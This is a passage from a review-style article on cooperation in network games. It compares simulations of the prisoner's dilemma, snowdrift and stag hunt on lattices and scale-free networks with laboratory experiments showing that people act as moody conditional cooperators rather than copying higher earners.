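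Results also depend on when mistakes occur. Maciejewski and colleagues considered errors made during copying. In a star where everyone cooperates and payoffs are summed, the leaves copy the hub almost every time because it earns much more. Where everyone defects, all payoffs are 0 and individuals copy only half the time. On a large star, new defectors therefore arise among cooperators about twice as often as new cooperators arise among defectors. Comparing a single cooperator's chance of taking over with a single defector's without correcting for this would make cooperation look more successful than it is.

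### Snowdrift games and stag hunts

In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors can stably coexist even without a network. With $R = 1$, $P = 0$ and $S = 2 - T$, a well-mixed population settles at a fraction $2 - T$ of cooperators. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied the game on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours. Both strategies still coexisted, but there were more cooperators than in the well-mixed population when $T$ was low and fewer when it was high.

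An earlier study by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had found that lattices promote cooperation in an equivalent game. Roca and colleagues traced the disagreement to the copying rule. Under the replicator rule, which Hauert and Doebeli used, the lattice increased cooperation only up to about $T = 1.15$, where a well-mixed population already has 85 per cent cooperators. Under unconditional imitation, which the earlier study used, it increased cooperation up to about $T = 1.7$, where a well-mixed population has 30 per cent.

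A lattice with many triangles preserves small areas where cooperators happen to be common at the start. In a snowdrift game, defectors earn more in these areas, so the cooperators there tend to switch to defection. In a stag hunt, cooperators earn more there, so the areas grow. Roca and colleagues illustrate this with $S = -0.65$ and $T = 0.65$, for which the threshold in a well-mixed population is 65 per cent cooperators. On an eight-neighbour lattice, a population that started with 50 per cent cooperators ended in full cooperation. The stag hunt remained a coordination game, but a smaller initial share of cooperators was enough for cooperation to take over.

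Heterogeneous networks can remove the snowdrift game's mixture of cooperators and defectors. On a homogeneous network, individuals keep switching between the two strategies. Hubs tend to stop switching once they cooperate, and the population moves partly or fully towards cooperation, as in the simulations by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts. This result depends on a low cost per link, since heterogeneous networks lost their advantage in Masuda's simulations when that cost was about 1.

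Degree variance has a less consistent effect on the stag hunt. It raised cooperation slightly under the replicator rule and lowered it under unconditional imitation. Iyer and Killingback found little difference between network types in a similar coordination game, with a single game per comparison. With an average degree of 4 and half the population cooperating at the start, cooperation won on all three network types up to a well-mixed threshold of about 0.83.

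### Triangles and links between similar individuals

Two networks with the same degrees can still differ in how many triangles they contain and in whether well-connected individuals are linked to one another. Roca and colleagues found that triangles explain most of the difference between lattices and random regular graphs. A square lattice with four neighbours per individual has no triangles and gave results much like those of a random regular graph. Lattices with six or eight neighbours have many triangles, and their results clearly differed from those of random regular graphs. Small-world networks, which keep most of a lattice's triangles but add some long-range links, gave almost the same results as lattices.

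This rule has exceptions. Networks made of tightly knit groups with only a few links between them contain many triangles but behave like a square lattice, which has none. Triangles seem to help cooperation spread only if they overlap.

Evidence is mixed on whether triangles increase cooperation in scale-free networks. Roca and colleagues cite a finding that they do, but Iyer and Killingback found practically no effect when they raised the clustering coefficient (the chance that two neighbours of an individual are linked) from 0 to 0.5. In their model, hubs earn no more than other individuals, so it cannot capture any effect of triangles on how hubs build up and protect their payoffs.

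Cooperation was, however, more common on scale-free networks where individuals tended to link to others of similar degree, including hubs to other hubs. This agrees with simulations by Santos and colleagues, in which cooperation was more common on Barabási-Albert networks than on randomly connected scale-free networks, although hubs in those simulations also had higher payoffs.

Average degree mattered more than either feature on the four real networks that Iyer and Killingback tested. Cooperation did well among high-energy physicists linked by joint papers and on a map of the internet, both with an average degree of about 5. It did poorly among astrophysicists, with an average of 23, and on a Facebook network, with an average of 48. The two networks where cooperation did well have opposite patterns of linking, since hubs tend to link to other hubs among the high-energy physicists and to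 nodes with few links on the internet.

The table gives the effects of the main changes. The entries for payoffs, copying and mutation refer to the prisoner's dilemma.

| Assumption | Effect on homogeneous networks | Effect on heterogeneous networks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged payoffs | Same as a smaller $\beta$; the mixture barely moves if selection is strong | Still one strategy, but usually defection; threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.92 |
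| One game per comparison | Full cooperation or full defection, depending on the cost | Same, with slightly less cooperation |
| Cost for each link | None | Hubs lose their advantage; at high cost, initial strategies persist |
| One contribution shared among all links | Same as a different $\beta$ | Threshold almost disappears and cooperation takes over |
| Copying only higher earners | Under unconditional imitation, small clusters of cooperators can freeze | Pockets of defectors can survive around cooperating hubs |
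| Best response instead of copying | Defection | Defection |
| Mutation in 1 per cent of updates | Mixture remains, with fewer cooperators | Threshold disappears and a mixture replaces it |
| Snowdrift game | Mixture remains; lattices often lower cooperation | More cooperation, sometimes complete |
| Stag hunt | Threshold remains; triangles lower it | Small effect that depends on the copying rule |

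## Experiments with people

In the models, individuals copy neighbours who earn more. Experiments with paid volunteers can test whether people do this, and whether strategies continue to coexist on homogeneous networks while one takes over on heterogeneous ones.

A direct test of the contrast would need many groups playing the same prisoner's dilemma, some on a homogeneous network and some on a heterogeneous one. The groups would start with different shares of cooperators, say 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and the experimenters would record whether cooperation tended to rise or fall from each level. Because volunteers choose their own actions, the experimenters would need a way to set these shares, such as adding computer players. If cooperation moved towards the same level from every start, that would indicate coexistence, whereas a threshold above which cooperation rose and below which it fell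 would indicate coordination.

No known experiment does all of this. The closest one put a single group of people on each kind of network.

### The comparison of a lattice with a heterogeneous network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. A computer placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a heterogeneous network, where each student had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Neighbours were anonymous and usually in different schools.

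In each round, a player had 20 seconds to choose one action, which applied to all of their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. These payoffs define a weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 10/7 (about 1.43). The instructions identified the actions by colour and did not mention a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew only that there would be roughly 50 to 70 rounds, and the games on fixed networks lasted 51.

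About 60 per cent of players cooperated at the start on both networks. Cooperation fell quickly to about 40 per cent and then more slowly to about 30 per cent, and its level over time was nearly identical on the two networks. In a control phase of 59 rounds, the computer gave the same players new neighbours every round, and cooperation was low from the beginning.

In simulations at this temptation, cooperators die out on a square lattice under the Fermi rule, but they dominated the scale-free networks that Szolnoki and colleagues simulated with summed payoffs. The students' behaviour matched neither result.

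Average cooperation also showed no significant trend with players' number of neighbours, but few players had many neighbours, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

The comparison is limited in what it can rule out because links were spread less unequally in the heterogeneous network than in a Barabási-Albert network. Its degree distribution, proportional to $k^{-2.7}$ between 2 and 16, implies that only about 17 of the 604 players had ten or more links. The standardised variance of the degrees is about 0.46, close to that of a grown network with random links and about a third of that of a Barabási-Albert network.

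The players also could not see how much hubs earned, because the screen showed each neighbour's payoff per link so that nobody could work out how many links a neighbour had. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 links, eight of them to cooperators, and a defecting leaf has two links, one of them to a cooperator. The hub earns 56 points and the leaf 10, but the screen shows 3.5 for the hub and 5 for the leaf. In the models, averaging payoffs this way removes most of the hubs' advantage.

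An experiment with one group per network cannot measure how much groups differ by chance, and they can differ a lot. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports that groups drawn from 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages split into lasting patterns of high or low contributions to a common pot. The study did not compare networks, but its result is a reason to test many groups on each one.

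### How people chose

An earlier lattice experiment helps explain why the network made so little difference. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. The payoffs had the same proportions, with 7 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator. The volunteers played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with neighbours who changed every round, then 58 in new fixed positions.

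Cooperation began above 50 per cent in the first part and levelled off after about 25 rounds. In the last part, it began at 32 per cent and levelled off sooner. With changing neighbours, it fluctuated around 20 per cent throughout, roughly the level where it settled with fixed neighbours.

Grujić and colleagues then tested whether the volunteers copied their best-earning neighbour, as in the classic simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May, and found that their choices fitted this rule no more often than chance would produce. More than 70 per cent of the choices fitted it, but with only two actions, many choices fit by accident. For example, a person who always defects appears to copy whenever the best earner nearby is a defector. When the team shuffled the players' positions a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices, the shuffled data fitted the rule about as well as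 the real data.

Copying the best earner also predicted the wrong level of cooperation. In simulations on the same small lattice with the same payoffs, this rule led to cooperation near zero or near 100 per cent, depending on how the simulation started, and never to the intermediate level that the volunteers reached.

Two other things did predict what people chose: how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and what they had done themselves. The lines fitted to all players in the first part give these probabilities of cooperating:

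| Own last action | No neighbour cooperated | All eight cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 41% | 66% |
| Defected | 25% | 27% |

People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too, while people who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Not everyone followed it, and the number of defectors grew after the first part of the experiment.

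| Type of player | First part | Changing neighbours | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, and among players with two, three and four links separately. The largest payoff difference a player saw among their neighbours did not predict the player's next action. The researchers attribute the slow decline in cooperation to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

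The fitted lines also show what kind of dynamic this behaviour produces. If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates and neighbours resemble random members of the population, the expected fraction in the next round is

$$x(0.413 + 0.248x) + (1-x)(0.254 + 0.016x)$$

This equals $x$ at only one point between 0 and 1, about 34 per cent. Cooperation tends to rise below that point and fall above it, so the behaviour leads to a mixture and has no threshold. Unlike the stable mixture $x_R$ in the simulations, this one does not need clusters of cooperators. It arises because people sometimes cooperate after defecting and often defect after cooperating, whatever their neighbours do.

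The calculation is rough. Grujić and colleagues ran a simulation on the actual lattice using their fits for the first part and obtained 28 per cent cooperation, but the volunteers settled at a lower level. One likely reason is that the fits treat all players alike, although some almost always defected.

Some evidence does support copying. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, also from 2010, fitted the Fermi rule to choices on much smaller lattices and found that payoffs had an effect, though players also often switched strategies spontaneously. Mittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such rules do not describe human decisions in the laboratory. They cite a 2014 paper in which Grujić, Arne Traulsen and others compared several lattice experiments, and whose title includes the words "payoff irrelevance".

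The spontaneous switching may not be random either. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) argues that people reason to some degree when they try other actions, whereas models usually have them pick cooperation or defection with equal probability. It also describes the experimental evidence that networks support cooperation as mixed.

### What this behaviour predicts for other networks

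Mittal and colleagues took the fits from the first part of the 2010 experiment and worked out the level of cooperation that they imply on any network. They start with people who ignore their neighbours. Such a person cooperates after defecting with probability 0.202 and defects after cooperating with probability 0.510. In the long run these two kinds of switch balance when the fraction of cooperators is

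$$\frac{0.202}{0.202+0.510} = 0.284$$

They then add the influence of neighbours as a small correction. Everyone in the experiment had eight neighbours, so the data cannot show whether people respond to the number of cooperating neighbours or to the fraction. If people respond to the fraction, the correction is 6.9 percentage points on every network, for a total of about 35 per cent. If they respond to the number, the correction is about 2.2 points plus 0.6 points for each link the average person has, for a total of about 33 per cent with four links each and 35 per cent with eight.

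Neither formula includes the variance of the degrees. People who react only to their neighbours' actions ignore payoffs, which give hubs their advantage in the models. The $\kappa$ condition, under which unequal degrees help cooperators, therefore does not apply to them.

This agrees with the 2012 experiment. Its two networks differed by less than one link per person on average, which would shift cooperation by about half a percentage point even if people responded to numbers. The predicted cooperation level of about 33 per cent is also close to the observed 30 per cent.

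However, the prediction rests on one game with one set of payoffs, and people may respond differently when cooperation is more rewarding. David Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and declined when it did not or when neighbours kept changing. Fixed links can therefore help sustain cooperation when the ratio is high enough, but this result concerns the number of neighbours rather than hubs.

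Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also expect different results when people choose their own partners. They cite experiments with groups of up to 20 people in which changing networks promoted cooperation.

### Fairness-minded people at the hubs

A heterogeneous network did change behaviour in one recent experiment, and it mattered who held the hubs. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the ultimatum game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed; if not, both get nothing.

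The team recruited 384 students in eight groups of 48, each with 24 proposers and 24 responders. In most groups, partners changed every round for the first 30 rounds. Each responder stated the lowest offer they would accept, and the experimenters labelled the six most demanding responders "leaders". Everyone then played 30 more rounds on a fixed network in which proposers were linked only to responders. Every proposer had four links throughout, and three arrangements of the responders differed as follows.

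| Arrangement | Responders' links | Position of the six leaders | Leaders' share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Four each | Random | 1/4 |
| Peripheral | Six with seven, eighteen with three | Three links each | 3/16 |
| Central | Six with seven, eighteen with three | Seven links each | 7/16 |

Offers were highest in the central arrangement, averaging 47.9 points over the last ten rounds, and lowest on the regular network. The central arrangement also had the fewest wasted points because proposers and responders agreed more often.

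The leaders' share of links explains how this works. Suppose leaders reject anything below 40 points and other responders accept 20. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60 from every partner. One who offers 20 keeps 80, but only from partners who are not leaders. If leaders make up a fraction $w$ of the partners, the higher offer pays better when

$$60 > 80(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac14$$

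In the central arrangement $w$ is 7/16, so the low offer earns only 45 on average and proposers do better by offering 40. More than 90 per cent of proposers made offers close to the one that would have earned the most against their neighbours' previous demands. As offers rose, ordinary responders who shared a proposer with a leader also became more demanding.

The peripheral arrangement fits this account less well. Its $w$ is only 3/16, so a low offer earns 65 and offers should have been at least as low as on the regular network. But offers were lowest on the regular network, which suggests that unequal degrees also raised offers in some other way. With two groups per arrangement, the difference could also be due to who took part.

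Han and colleagues added a fourth arrangement, in which the same people played on a regular network and then on the heterogeneous one with leaders at the centre. Average offers in the last ten rounds rose from 46.9 to 49.5. Some of the increase may come from practice, because everyone played the regular network first.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were only weakly heterogeneous. The hubs also had influence because proposers were responding to the threat of rejection, so nobody had to copy a rich neighbour as players do in the simulations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-placed individuals can shift a group, but it does not test whether payoff-based copying leads to coordination.

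### Games in which people gain by matching

In coordination games, people gain by making the same choice as their neighbours, so it makes sense to follow them. A hub can then influence many people because many people see its choice. Experiments with these games test whether the network helps or hinders a group in settling on one choice.

The clearest evidence that hubs help people coordinate comes from *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009). The experimenters gave 36 students one minute to agree on red or blue, and paid them only if all 36 chose the same colour. Some students would earn more if the group agreed on red, and others if it agreed on blue. Each student saw their neighbours' current choices and how many other links each neighbour had. The networks all had about 101 links, arranged either at random (Erdős-Rényi graphs) or by preferential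 attachment (as in Barabási-Albert networks).

When 18 students preferred each colour, groups agreed in 20 of 27 runs on the preferential-attachment networks and in 11 of 27 on the random ones. The experimenters then gave the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students a preference for one colour and everyone else a preference for the other. Groups agreed in 24 of 27 runs, always on the colour the well-connected minority preferred. The majority colour usually led at first, before the minority's choice spread.

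This resembles the simulations in which hubs settle on a strategy and the rest of the population follows. The cause differs, because nobody earned anything until everyone agreed, so there were no rich neighbours to copy. Many participants reported following well-connected neighbours, or holding out longer when they had many links themselves. In the 2012 prisoner's dilemma experiment, by contrast, participants could not see how many links a neighbour had.

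Degree mattered less in a second experiment from the same laboratory. *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010) again used 36 students, who now had three minutes to agree on one of nine colours and earned two dollars each if they all did. The starting network was a chain of six tightly knit groups of six, in which everyone had between five and seven links. The experimenters made 18 networks by replacing anywhere from none to nearly all of these links with random ones.

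Players agreed on a single colour in 17 of the 18 runs. They usually narrowed nine colours down to two or three quickly, and tightly knit groups then competed over the remaining colours for most of the run. Agreement took longer on the more clustered networks, and the one failure occurred on the chain without random links. There, most players had adopted one colour before another spread from a single group that had held out, and both were still in use when time ran out.

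The same students also played the opposite game, in which everyone had to differ from their neighbours. All 18 runs succeeded, but random links made this task slower. Xia and colleagues later derived the same pattern for individuals who choose their best reply.

A person's number of links correlated only weakly with their influence on others, at 0.21 for effects on neighbours and 0.10 for effects on the final outcome. Judd and colleagues conclude that influence depended more on the individual than on their position in the network. The experiment does not isolate the effect of hubs, because adding random links made the number of links per person more unequal and also reduced clustering.

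Experimenters can test clustering on its own by giving everyone the same number of links. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) did this in *Coordination on Networks*, using a stag hunt in four sessions of 20 people. Two stag hunters earned 5 each, and two hare hunters earned 3 each. When a stag hunter met a hare hunter, the stag hunter earned 1 and the hare hunter 4. In a well-mixed population, hunting stag therefore earns more only if over two thirds of players do it. Everyone had five neighbours, either on a random regular graph or on a network of four tightly knit groups of five. Participants in each session played 30 rounds on each of four networks, two of each kind.

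The team first simulated players who always choose their best reply:

| Initial stag hunters | Random regular graph | Four tightly knit groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always all hare | All hare in 90% of runs; otherwise one group keeps hunting stag |
| About 80% | All stag in 92% of runs; otherwise divided | Divided in 96% of runs; otherwise all stag |

Both networks have equal degrees, but players on one usually settle on a single choice, while players on the other often stay divided. When the simulated players made occasional mistakes, every run ended with everyone hunting hare.

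Groups converged on stag hunting no more often on the clustered network than on the random one, although simulations had also suggested that clustering would help people reach this better outcome. The participants did not simply choose their best reply, and simulations matched the laboratory results only after Antonioni and colleagues gave simulated players the rule that the participants had used.

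Antonioni and colleagues describe earlier stag hunt experiments with conflicting results on the effect of the network. Players on a ring with two neighbours each tended to settle on the safe choice, while well-mixed groups more often reached the better outcome. Alessandra Cassar found that small-world networks favoured the better outcome. In another experiment, with only six people per network, most groups reached it regardless of the network's structure.

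*The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) reports an experiment on naming, where no answer is inherently best. Pairs of players saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *the name game*, 2015). Nobody received a reward for agreement across the whole group.

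Centola and Baronchelli compared groups of 24 in which each person met only four fixed neighbours with groups in which anyone could meet anyone. Several names survived in different parts of the group when neighbours were fixed, whether the network was ring-like or random, but a single name took over when anyone could meet anyone. A single name also took over in larger mixed populations, and The Durango Herald reports a convention emerging among almost 100 people.

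The fixed networks gave everyone the same number of links, so the division again occurred on homogeneous networks. It may not have been permanent, since players had only a limited number of rounds. It also differs from the coexistence found in the simulated prisoner's dilemma, because here a local majority reinforces itself and a name gains no advantage from being rare.

Links between hubs helped cooperators take over in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, but shorter distances between subgroup leaders did not help people reach consensus in *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (Jones and Christakis, 2024). The experiment had 3,456 participants in 216 groups and varied the distance between leaders from one link to four.

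### Are the experiments too short?

Simulated populations often take far longer to settle than a laboratory session allows. In the 2012 experiment, each person could revise their choice about 50 times, which corresponds roughly to 50 generations in a model. In the simulations by Pinheiro and colleagues, the gradient on a homogeneous network took up to 100 generations to settle, and many studies measure final cooperation only after thousands of generations. Cooperation among the students was still falling slowly when the game ended.

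A short experiment therefore cannot establish where a population would end up, but it can show how people make individual choices. The 1,229 students made about 61,000 choices after seeing the results of a previous round, and payoff differences did not help predict those choices. If people do not copy higher earners, more rounds would not produce the takeovers that depend on such copying.

Very weak copying could have escaped notice, however, and it can be enough in the models, where the full takeovers on Barabási-Albert networks occurred at $\beta = 0.1$. Hubs' total payoffs are so large that a neighbour can earn 17 more than an individual, who then copies that neighbour with probability 0.85 at this selection strength. Payoffs per link in the 2012 experiment differed by at most 1.43 in the same units, which gives a probability of only 0.54. By showing players payoffs per link, the experimenters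 removed the large differences that would have made weak copying visible.

The 2010 lattice experiment showed participants total payoffs, but everyone had eight neighbours. The case against copying is therefore strong for people with equal numbers of links but weaker for heterogeneous networks, where nobody has yet tested whether people in a prisoner's dilemma would copy a hub whose total payoff they could see.

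Laboratory choices may also differ from slower changes in behaviour. Mittal and colleagues distinguish the quick reactions of players in a repeated game from the spread of unfamiliar or difficult practices, which people may adopt only after several of their neighbours have done so. They regard the Fermi rule with strong selection as closer to the spread of such practices, about which an hour-long game with anonymous neighbours provides little evidence.
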